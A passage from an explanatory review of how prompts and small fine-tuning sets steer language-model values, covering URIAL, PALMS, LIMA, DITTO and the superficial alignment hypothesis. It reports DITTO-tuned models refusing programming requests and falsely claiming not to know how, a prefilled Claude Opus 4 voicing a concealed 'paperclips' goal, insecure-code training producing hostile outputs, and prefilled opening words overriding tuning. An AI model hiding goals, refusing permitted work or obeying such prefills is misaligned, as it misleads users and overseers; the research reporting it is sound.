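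Adding good examples helped at first, but the gains levelled off between 10 and 30 examples. Careful selection improved scores with fewer examples. One extra example, picked from 100 candidates for its effect on the benchmark score, raised Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more raised it to 7.81. The tuned version of the model scored 8.27. Using the same benchmark to choose examples and evaluate them inflates the scores, but the prompt with one extra example also did better on a second benchmark.

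The second-turn scores are poor partly because URIAL's examples all end after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question and answer to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples under a separate heading raised it to 6.71. With both changes, Mistral-7B v0.2's score rose from 5.55 to 6.31. The tuned versions of the two models still scored about a point higher, at 7.73 and 7.21.

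A fairer comparison for a short prompt is fine-tuning on an equally small dataset. On the first turn, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. On the second turn, fine-tuning was consistently better, although both methods used only single-turn examples. This suggests that fine-tuning generalized to multi-turn conversations, while prompting mostly failed to.

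### Naming a value and showing it

MT-Bench mainly measures how well a model carries out instructions, so a model can score highly without following norms that conflict with what the user wants or that people disagree about. Research on values more directly tests whether models follow such norms, usually with models that have already been post-trained.

The simplest approach is to name the value in the prompt. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) asked a 13-billion-parameter model to continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. The baseline prompt asked for a short response. The second prompt, which contained no examples, asked for a short response that "aligns with the value", such as benevolence or security. A classifier checked whether the value was present before and after the reply. A reply gained a point if it added or kept the value, lost a point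 if the value disappeared, and lost half a point if the value was absent throughout.

The average score across ten values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rose from 0.57 to 0.83. The score for achievement rose from 0.57 to 0.93, but the score for conformity rose only from 0.44 to 0.54. The classifier is a weak point. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.66 on labelled data. It may also respond to words associated with a value, which a model is likely to use when the prompt names that value. The experiment shows that an instruction can change the tone of a reply a good deal, but a reply that sounds benevolent may still give bad advice.

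*Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) compared telling a model which of two values to put first with showing it examples. The study used 1,730 dilemmas, written by language models, in which two values conflict. In one, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife and must choose between truth and loyalty. The researchers recorded each model's own choice, then prompted it to put the other value first, using either a sentence such as "Truth is more important than Loyalty" or examples of choices that followed that priority.

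Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched its choice in 83.1% of cases when the prompt stated the priority, and in at most 44.1% when the prompt showed it through examples. For GPT-4o the figures were 71.0% and 40.0%. One example had little effect (Claude switched in only 13.6% of cases), and five worked much better. Ten were hardly better than five for most models, and for Qwen2-72B the switch rate fell from 28.3% with five to 18.7% with ten.

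Even these figures may overstate how well examples steer a model. As Yuan and colleagues describe the design, the chosen action in the examples is always the first one listed or always the second. A model could copy the position without responding to the value and still count as having switched.

Examples are more ambiguous than a stated rule because they can fit several norms at once. Three conversations in which an assistant corrects medical mistakes fit "correct false beliefs", but also "be cautious about medicine" and "disagree with the user". The model has to guess which one the developer meant. The models in this comparison are from 2024 and earlier, and stronger ones may guess better, but no model can learn a distinction from examples that don't contain it.

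### What happens to the other values

Steering a model toward one value may also shift its other values. To measure this, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, built a dataset of 264 everyday scenes from 12 countries. For each scene, they generated actions that express or suppress each of 56 specific values, 29,568 cases in all. A model rates the actions on a five-point scale, with and without a steering prompt. Chen and Shen convert the ratings into scores from −1 to 1 and group them into the ten broad values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory.

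Their steering prompt contains two, four or eight examples, each with a scene, an action and a decision to take it or not. It also names the value, defines it and says whether the decisions reinforce or suppress it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the examples. The gain is the change in the target value's average score, and Chen and Shen treat a positive gain as success whichever direction they were steering in. Some of their results were:

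| Model | Aim | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Suppress hedonism | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | Suppress hedonism | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | Suppress stimulation | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini | Reinforce universalism | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reinforce security | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The same kind of prompt had a large effect on one model and almost none on another. It moved GPT-4o mini in the wrong direction on stimulation every time. More examples did not reliably help. For universalism, which covers concerns such as equality and protecting nature, the direction of the effect depended on the number of examples.

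To measure side effects, Chen and Shen calculated how strongly the shifts in each pair of values correlate across cases, and combined the correlations into one number, nVAT:

nVAT = √(sum of squared correlations) / √10

There are 10 values. With prompts, nVAT stayed between about 0.09 and 0.15 in every experiment. Chen and Shen argue that prompts with similar gains can have different downsides, and that the values that change together form a pattern like the one psychologists find in people.

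An nVAT of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.04 between two different values, which is weak, although an average can hide a few stronger correlations. This calculation excludes each value's perfect correlation with itself, as the published figures must, because nVAT could not otherwise be below 1. The measure would also miss a value that shifted by the same amount in every case, for which Chen and Shen define a separate measure.

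In one case, a four-example prompt meant to reduce the model's desire for power also made it less helpful. In the scene, families crowd into a community centre for free health checks. Before steering, the model says it would guide families to services and offer to watch their children. After steering, it chooses to wait quietly and let families manage alone. Chen and Shen picked such cases because the change was large, so the cases do not indicate how often such side effects occur.

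### The choice and order of examples

Lin and colleagues tested whether URIAL depends on its particular examples by replacing all three. Mistral-7B's average score went from 4.63 to 4.64. This suggests that the general quality of responses doesn't depend much on which examples are used, but the test covered only one replacement set on one model, and the same rules preceded both sets. Zhao and colleagues found that the source of the examples mattered. Three random examples from a carefully built dataset did as well as URIAL's or better, while three from a lower-quality dataset did worse.

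*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on how order affects models' answers to moral questions. It tested models on 14 choices between two patients who needed a transplant. Each model's earlier questions and answers stayed in the prompt, where they could act much like examples. When the researchers shuffled the cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred a different patient in 43% of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 14%, but in 36% when it answered each case with no history. Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its preference.

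Nearly all the changes occurred where the patients differed in their number of dependent family members. Models consistently favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, but showed no consistent preference about dependants. Context seems to matter most where a model's own preference is weak, which is also where a developer might most want examples to determine the choice.

The order of the options within a question can also matter. Dickerson and colleagues found that describing Patient B first changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference in 36% of cases. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) therefore presented every pair of moral situations in both orders. It notes that order and wording also sway people's moral judgements, and that researchers have not settled whether they sway language models more.

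### What a prompt can and cannot secure

A prompt suits norms that vary between users or situations. A developer can read it, change it in a minute and test it the same day, while changing a norm in the weights requires another round of training. The evidence favours stating the norm and using examples to show how it applies. It also favours including at least one example for each kind of situation that matters, including later turns of a conversation.

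Lin and colleagues do not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for tuning, which they say may still be needed for programming, mathematics and work as an agent. Askell and colleagues note that a prompt may only lead a model to imitate the honest people in its training data, whereas developers want it to be honest about its own abilities. An assistant that copies a helpful travel agent might wrongly imply that it can book a flight. Similarly, examples of confident, accurate corrections could make a model sound confident about a medical question it cannot answer.

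A base model also gives the prompt no special priority, treating it as more text to continue. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can delete the prompt. Every user message and model reply adds to the context. If the model has already agreed with two false claims about antibiotics, the conversation contains two examples of agreement that are closer to the next reply than the developer's examples are.

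## How much can training on a small set of examples change?

Three studies published between 2021 and 2024 found that fine-tuning on a small set of examples can change a model a good deal, even though a few dozen pages is very little text compared with the large part of the internet a base model has already learned from. The models they tested are long out of date and the scores are now mostly of historical interest, but later research is still testing the claims.

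### Eighty answers written to match a position

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, started from norms and worked backwards to the data. Both were at OpenAI, and they used GPT-3. PALMS has seven steps, which they carried out as follows:

1. **Choose topics.** They picked eight sensitive categories, including health, relationships, political opinion and terrorism.
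2. **Write positions.** On health, the model should not diagnose or prescribe, and should oppose unconventional medicine as a scientific alternative to treatment. On human characteristics, it should treat beauty and likeability as subjective.
3. **Write questions.** Of the 80 questions, 70 covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other 10 targeted categories where the model had done badly. One asked what makes a person beautiful.
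4. **Write answers.** A professional writer produced answers of 40 to 340 words in an encyclopaedic style, without anecdotes or the first person. Solaiman and Dennison supplied outlines for the 10 targeted questions and edited the other answers to fit the positions.
5. **Fine-tune.** The model went through the 80 pairs twice, at a learning rate about 30 times lower than the default.
6. **Evaluate.** They tested the model on new questions.
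7. **Repeat steps as needed.** They did one round of improvements to the dataset.

The final test had 40 questions, five per category, and each model answered every question three times. Three people then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, received these average ratings:

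| Category | Base model | After PALMS |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

When asked how to treat cancer, the base model recommended a diet and disparaged oncologists, while the fine-tuned model told the user to see a doctor and listed the usual treatments. But a rating near 4 did not guarantee a good answer. When a child described sexual abuse by a teacher, the fine-tuned model recognised the abuse and suggested people to tell, but also told the child to be "very grateful" for having a choice.

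Solaiman and Dennison tried eight sizes of GPT-3, and ratings improved more in larger models. The model also did well on unfamiliar questions, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set. The training set's coverage may still have mattered, because the two categories that improved least concern terrorism and sexual consent, and none of the five targeted questions that they published is about either subject. Those five concern beauty, likeability, a boss who yells, a cheating spouse and a violent spouse. This evidence is only suggestive, because the other five targeted questions are unpublished.

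### Good prose, or the right positions?

To check whether any well-written text would improve the model, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia that took no particular stance. Perspective, an automated toxicity detector, scored these models between the base models and the PALMS models. At the largest size, the base model was the most toxic and the PALMS model the least, so well-written text helped somewhat, but the PALMS dataset helped more.

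However, the control passages were not answers to questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the positions the answers take from the effect of training on 80 calm, well-organised answers, most of them on ordinary subjects. Eighty neutral question-answer pairs would have been a better control. Solaiman and Dennison suggest another control, a dataset written to express the opposite values.

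The size of the dataset was also based on tests of the answers' form. In early experiments with the 175-billion-parameter model, punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question mostly stopped improving at around 60 examples. These results don't tell a developer how many examples it takes to teach a model a value.

The largest model lost little general ability from the fine-tuning. On 11 of 18 tests, which included arithmetic, trivia and word puzzles, its score changed by less than one percentage point. The biggest drop was 2.1 points, on adding six-digit numbers.

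### Side effects on other values

Solaiman and Dennison also looked for biases by having the models complete phrases about gender, religion and race, 800 times per phrase, and recording the most common descriptive word. After fine-tuning, some derogatory words disappeared, but new associations replaced them. The largest model's top word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual". One smaller model's word for women became "Tomboy", and another's for Jewish people became "Intelligence". Two of the smaller fine-tuned models still linked Muslims with terrorism. A single top word is a crude measure, and the words varied widely between base models of different sizes, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

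Later research has measured side effects more carefully, with much larger datasets. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models on one value at a time, using 4,000 comparisons or 5,000 demonstrations per value. They then scored how far each model's choices followed other values when values conflicted. If the score for another value rose from a to a′, they calculated the effect as

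(a′ − a) / (1 − a)

This is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. If the score fell, they divided by *a* instead, so −1 means the model stopped following the other value altogether.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost useless for predicting these effects before training, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.45. So a team that writes positions as in PALMS probably can't tell from the wording which other values will shift, and would still need to test the trained model even if it used the better predictor.

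The positions in PALMS were also a particular group's choice. Solaiman and Dennison write that the positions reflect "one cultural lens", that of the United States, and were influenced by US law and industry priorities. The raters judged whether answers matched these positions, so their scores don't show that people elsewhere would approve of the answers. Writing a new dataset for another culture would cost little compared with training a model, but Solaiman and Dennison warn that the process may work less well for cultures that are rare in the base model's training data.

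### A thousand examples of a good assistant

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used more examples and had a more general aim. They fine-tuned LLaMa, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 demonstrations to make it a good all-round assistant, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Of the demonstrations, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote 200 more and took 50 from an existing dataset. They wanted the prompts to vary as much as possible and the answers to share one style.

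People then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of five other models. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4, whose response people preferred in the other 57% of cases. The comparison with the fifth model is more telling. It was the same LLaMa model trained on 52,000 examples from a dataset called Alpaca, and it tended to produce worse responses than LIMA.

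The test somewhat resembled the training data. Members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. A separate group wrote the training prompts, but the two groups had been in contact, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this gave them some shared assumptions. LIMA failed on four of 20 prompts of a kind absent from the training set and on six of 50 prompts in a general sample, but these samples are too small to establish a difference in failure rates.

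To find out which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller LLaMa model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the score by half a point. Varied questions worked better than wikiHow's, which are all "how to" questions. Increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold made no clear difference. Under the grading instructions, only answers with an easy-to-follow structure, such as headings or bullet points, could get the top mark. A model can learn to structure answers this way from relatively few examples, so more examples may still help with norms that depend on judgement.

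### More data and cleaner data

Later results support some of this. Zeng and Mai (2026), in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, converted three existing collections of moral judgements into 421,662 training examples. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mixtures of these and general instructions, and checked whether its choices of action matched the values it endorsed. The consistency score was 0.8485 with no moral examples, peaked at 0.8521 when moral examples made up 10% of the mixture, and fell to 0.8378 at 70%. With one run per mixture, differences this small could be noise. The model trained only on moral examples couldn't answer in the format the test required. A large number of examples therefore did very little, although the experiment did not include a small, carefully written set for comparison.

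Careful selection doesn't always help, either. *IKS-Instruct* (2026) describes a dataset for teaching models about Indian knowledge systems. Its researchers expected a smaller, cleaner version to produce a better model, but it didn't. A panel of AI judges scored all the fine-tuned versions between 6.1 and 6.4, and gave 6.54 to a strong general-purpose model with no training on the dataset. In an earlier pilot, the base model had shown almost none of the specialist knowledge. There is less reason to expect a thousand examples to be enough when they have to supply facts as well as a style.

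### Thirty conversations and six formats

LIMA was first trained only on single exchanges. In ten live conversations, it often referred back sensibly to earlier messages but failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 conversations to the training data and retrained the base model on all 1,030 examples. The new version failed on one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%.

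A few examples also helped LIMA write structured documents. It had trouble when a prompt specified the parts an answer should contain. After training with six more examples that had such requirements, including a product page with set sections, it could write a marketing plan with the requested headings, even though no example contained a marketing plan. This evidence comes from a handful of test prompts, but it fits the result for conversations. A few well-chosen examples can correct a specific weakness once someone has identified it.

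### From seven demonstrations to thousands of comparisons

Even 1,000 examples are far too many to ask of one person who wants a model to write emails in their voice. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten. DITTO assumes that the user's own text is better than anything the model writes, so it can generate comparisons without anyone making them by hand.

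If a user supplies seven demonstrations, DITTO first fine-tunes the model on them briefly, stopping before the model memorises them. The model then writes ten responses to each of the seven prompts. Pairing each response with the user's demonstration for that prompt gives 70 comparisons. DITTO trains the model on comparisons for ten steps using DPO, has the updated model write 70 new responses, and repeats. Four rounds of sampling produce 280 pairs of a demonstration and a model response.

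DITTO also assumes that the model improves from round to round, so it ranks later responses above earlier ones:

demonstrations ≽ latest responses ≽ … ≽ first responses

With four rounds, this ranking gives another 4,200 possible pairs. Of the comparisons used in training, 70% paired a demonstration with a current response, 20% paired one with an older response, and 10% paired a later response with an earlier one. The older responses keep the model from returning to earlier behavior that training had removed. In tests on emails and blog posts, DITTO won 70.1% of comparisons with other methods. Removing the comparisons between demonstrations and older responses lowered this win rate to 63.6%, and removing those between rounds lowered it to 68.1%. Generating all the responses at the start, instead of new ones in each round, lowered it to 57.3%.

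Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DITTO also makes the model's usual phrasing less likely, which matters if the model starts every email with "I hope this email finds you well."

### How well DITTO imitates a person

Shaikh and colleagues used seven texts each from 20 authors and trained a separate version of Mistral 7B for each author. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs more closely resembled a real text by that author. They also ran a study with 16 people, many of them PhD students used to prompting language models. Each participant wrote four demonstration emails, then made 20 blind comparisons between outputs for new email tasks. The table shows how often each method won against the others:

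| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles | Study participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| Mistral with the demonstrations in its prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% | not tested |
| GPT-4 with the participant's own prompt | not tested | not tested | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

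Across the two sets of texts, DITTO averaged about 12 points higher than supervised fine-tuning, 33 higher than prompting the same model with the demonstrations, and 18 higher than prompting GPT-4 with them. Its lead over GPT-4 on emails and blogs was not statistically significant. The study participants' preferences matter more than GPT-4's judgments because the participants were judging imitations of their own writing.

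Most of the benefit came from the first few demonstrations. Compared with a single demonstration, two raised the win rate by 5% in relative terms, three by 12%, and seven by 15%, so the gains levelled off from about the fourth.

These experiments tested personal style, not ethics. DITTO treats every response by the model as worse than the demonstration, even one that fully meets the norm. If the demonstrations politely correct medical myths and the model writes a polite correction in different words, training makes that correction less likely. This makes sense for imitating someone's voice, where a departure is a fault, but it suits honesty less well because many different replies can be equally honest.

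### Has prompting caught up?

Shaikh and colleagues put the demonstrations in the prompt but did not describe the author's style. In *HyPerAlign*, Gârbacea and Tan (2025) had a language model infer a description of the style from the same kind of demonstrations, then put that description in the prompt. With Mistral 7B, from the model family that DITTO had fine-tuned, this method's outputs beat DITTO's in about 67% of comparisons on emails and blogs, and about 67% on news. With GPT-4, they won 97% of comparisons on emails and blogs and 55% on news. One of the five models lost to DITTO on news more often than it won.

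The judge was another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and its instructions included the inferred descriptions as criteria, which favours outputs written to match them. The advantage of training over prompting is therefore less certain than it appeared from the 2024 results, and the new results fit the evidence that stating a value works better than showing it through examples.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a newer training method that adapted a 4-billion-parameter model to preferences such as concise or casual writing after a handful of interactions. This sometimes worked better than stating the preferences in the model's prompt.

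### Why a few examples can be enough

A base model can already produce many kinds of text, so the examples only need to make some kinds more likely. Suppose it treats the antibiotics message as part of a reference page 20% of the time and as part of a forum thread 80% of the time. On reference pages it corrects the false belief in 95% of cases, and in forum threads in 10%. Its overall chance of correcting the user is

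0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27

If training on 80 encyclopaedic answers raises the share of reference pages to 90%, the chance becomes

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.87

None of the 80 answers has to mention antibiotics. The numbers are invented, but Solaiman and Dennison explain their results in much the same way. They think the model was drawing on similar text from its original training data. Zhou and colleagues make a more general claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gains almost all its knowledge before post-training.

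DITTO's results also suggest that small sets of examples rely on earlier training. Shaikh and colleagues prompted and fine-tuned the base version of Mistral with the demonstrations. It won only about 10% of comparisons against DITTO, which started from a version already trained to follow instructions. They concluded that a handful of demonstrations cannot teach a model both to follow instructions and to imitate a person.

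Training on a small set of examples can also teach a model harmful norms. Solaiman and Dennison expected that their process could make GPT-3 support nearly any position, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that DITTO could help people undo a model's alignment.

### Gaps, overfitting and poor writing

Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training demonstrations refused a harmful request in whole or in part and explained why, and the model followed this norm inconsistently. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address. But when a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbor's barking dog to help it sleep, the model recommended a drug and explained how to give it. LIMA was more likely to respond unsafely when the harm was implicit like this. Zhou and colleagues also found the model less robust than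 a commercial product, because an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample could often produce a weak response.

Training on a few examples can cause other problems. DITTO's imitations got worse after more than six rounds of training. Even with the normal amount, the model often refused to write programs and claimed not to know how. In a test, one author's model fell from 0.31 to 0.13 on programming. Shaikh and colleagues avoided the loss by using the personalised weights only for suitable requests and sending programming tasks to the original model.

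As LIMA's training continued, the model got worse at predicting held-out answers from Stack Exchange, which normally indicates overfitting, but its own answers improved. So Zhou and colleagues had to choose the final version by reading responses to 50 other prompts.

A model trained on a small set may also generalise poorly to other kinds of text. *MoVa* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini on recognising the moral concerns expressed in a text. On new kinds of text, the model often did worse after fine-tuning on 50 or 300 examples than with prompting alone. With 3,000 examples, it became better at recognising care, authority and fairness, but worse at recognising loyalty and sanctity. Recognising moral language is a different task from behaving well, so this result is only indirect evidence about how assistants behave.

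Each answer has more influence in a small set, so the quality of the writing matters a great deal. One of the researchers wrote the answers for the first version of the PALMS dataset. The fine-tuned model's answers were as poor as the examples and tended to be more biased, although nobody measured the bias formally, so Solaiman and Dennison hired a professional writer.

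## Do the examples teach new norms or bring out old ones?

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's good results with the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and post-training then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. A subdistribution is one of the kinds of text a base model can produce, such as reference pages or forum threads. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training.

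### Why the answer matters

In the last section's invented example, the model treated the antibiotics message as part of a reference page 90% of the time after training. But training did not change what the model does in a forum thread, where it still corrects the false belief only 10% of the time.

Suppose the user now writes in slang that is 20 times as common in forum threads as on reference pages. The odds in favour of a reference page fall from 9:1 to 9:20, and the chance of a correction falls from 87% to 36%. If training had instead taught the model to correct false beliefs in forum threads too, say 90% of the time, the chance would be 92% with the same slang.

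Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply a similar idea to characters. They argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant, while others remain available. In one demonstration, they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using a phrase about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal of dangerous AIs in fiction, and then gave the user a harmless answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, so it probably came from stories in the pretraining data. A few words were enough to bring the character out, though this is a single hand-picked case.

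Training examples can also select the wrong character. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes it on request is following instructions. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers. Their account also gives post-training a larger role than the superficial alignment hypothesis does, since refining a character can change it.

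### Comparing models token by token

The most direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from Lin and colleagues, who compared base and tuned models before designing the URIAL prompt. They had the tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's token.

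Across 1,000 questions, the base and tuned versions of Llama-2-7B had the same top choice of token at 77.7% of positions. At 92.2% of positions, the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three. Results were similar for two other pairs of models, whose tuned versions had received only supervised fine-tuning. Tuning most affected words such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry", which set the tone, organise the answer or begin a refusal. Words that carry facts mostly stayed the same. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the base model's top choices included "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight. The two models also differed less as an answer went on.

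These percentages make tuning look less important than it is. The base model's top choice differed at about 22 of every 100 tokens, even though it was always continuing the tuned model's text and never had to start a good answer by itself. The count also gives every token equal weight, while a norm can depend on a single word. A reply to the antibiotics user that starts with "Yes" will probably go on to agree, and one that starts with "Actually" will probably go on to correct the user. Given the tuned model's first word, a base model could match every later word and still break the norm when it has to choose the first word itself.

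The comparison therefore supports the idea that tuning mostly selects among things the model can already write. It also points to a weakness. Tuning has the most effect on the opening words of a reply, so anyone who can write those words can override it there.

### How much fits in the last layer?

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of post-training a shallow change could reproduce. A language model's internal layers process the text, and its last layer turns the result into a score for each possible next token. The researchers kept the base model's internal layers fixed and trained only an adjustment to the last layer, to match the tuned model's probabilities as closely as possible. This adjustment can change which words the model favours but not how it processes a question. The researchers call what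 it captures "superficial knowledge".

| Model | Maths problems solved | Harm score (lower is better) | Answers both truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 4% | 3.84 | 34% |
| Llama-2-7B, adjusted last layer | 14% | 1.00 | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned | 23% | 1.00 | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 7% | 4.34 | 23% |
| Llama-2-13B, adjusted last layer | 23% | 1.00 | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B, tuned | 32% | 1.00 | 71% |

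The adjusted models matched the tuned ones on harmful requests and on a separate test of toxic language. They achieved only 58% of the tuned models' improvement in mathematics and 78% on *TruthfulQA*. In a problem about the price of pastries, the adjusted model set out its steps much as the tuned model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894. The tuned model got the correct total, $694.

Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is more than superficial knowledge. Their evidence is stronger for mathematics than for truthfulness, where the smaller model fell short by only two percentage points and the larger one by 16. The perfect safety scores are also limited evidence, because a model can pass that test by refusing anything that resembles a harmful request, and a refusal is easy to word. Correcting a false belief about antibiotics is more like the truthfulness test, because the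 model has to get the facts right.

### Do more examples keep helping?

If post-training only selects a format, its benefits should level off after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning base models from three families on datasets of increasing size. The tasks were mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps of reasoning. Accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

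P ∝ D^(1/b)

Under a power law, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 5, the factor would be about 1.15, so one doubling would raise accuracy from 40% to 46%, and a second would raise it to 53%.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting improved quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as more were added. The results therefore support the hypothesis about format but not about performance.

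They then compared two versions of Llama-3-8B. The version trained on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations solved 14.7% of the maths problems, while the version trained on 1,000 maths examples solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses using the grading prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24% of the time. A judge can therefore favour responses written in an assistant's style even when the answers are wrong, and much of the early support for the hypothesis came from judges' preferences.

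These tasks don't test norms such as honesty, but the difference between format and reasoning fits the earlier suggestion that norms requiring judgement may need more examples.

### Rare behaviour and new behaviour

Steady improvement does not prove that post-training has created an ability. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue that training has elicited a behaviour if the base model could already produce it in a realistic number of attempts, however rare it was. Training creates an ability only if the model can now do something it previously could not do in a realistic number of attempts, for example because it learned from a stronger model's demonstrations or interacted with tools. They consider this distinction more important than whether the developer uses supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

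The exponential solution for RLHF shows how elicitation can look like creation. For two responses a and b, it gives

log(π*(a) / π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b)) / β

Suppose the starting model agrees with the antibiotics user half the time and corrects the belief one time in a thousand, and the correction's reward is 2 points higher than agreement's. After training with β = 1, agreement is still about 68 times as likely as the correction. With β = 0.2, the correction becomes about 44 times as likely as agreement. In tests before and after training, the model would appear to have learned something new, although it could already write the correction before training.

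What is within a base model's reach depends on how many samples someone is willing to draw, and Li and Liu do not offer a single way to measure it. Still, a base model trained on medical websites can almost certainly write a polite correction, so post-training probably elicits that norm. Admitting ignorance is a harder case because the model has to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, and an example of someone else saying "I don't know" does not teach it where its own knowledge ends.

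### How short a program is enough?

Part of the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measure of information, the length of the shortest program that makes a model good enough at a task:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, using θ, is at least δ }

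Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P the program. The program's length includes any prompt, training data or extra weights it uses, but not the model itself or standard software libraries. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a model is available.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs from compressed prompts, compressed training examples and small sets of added weights. The size of each program is an upper limit on the information needed. On grade-school maths problems, their three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 545-byte program raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program, about the size of a photograph, raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs hardly improved on that.

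The best instruction-following scores needed longer programs, of slightly more than 1.25 megabytes, and the smallest model's maths score levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes. This helps explain Raghavendra and colleagues' results, since a little information can produce a good score while the best score takes far more. For models that had already been through post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, but their post-training data had included the training sets for both tasks.

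The third task was translation, so the 151-kilobyte figure is not direct evidence about norms. Measuring a norm this way would require a rule for scoring responses, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as, for example, a polite correction. The score is also an average over a given set of prompts, so a program that works on 95% of ordinary prompts could fail on every unusual one and still count as a success.

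If a program of a few hundred bytes can bring out a behaviour, a similarly short text might suppress it, so a short program is not necessarily reassuring. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest using their measure to study how much easier an unsafe task becomes when a model's weights are released.

### Are some values locked in?

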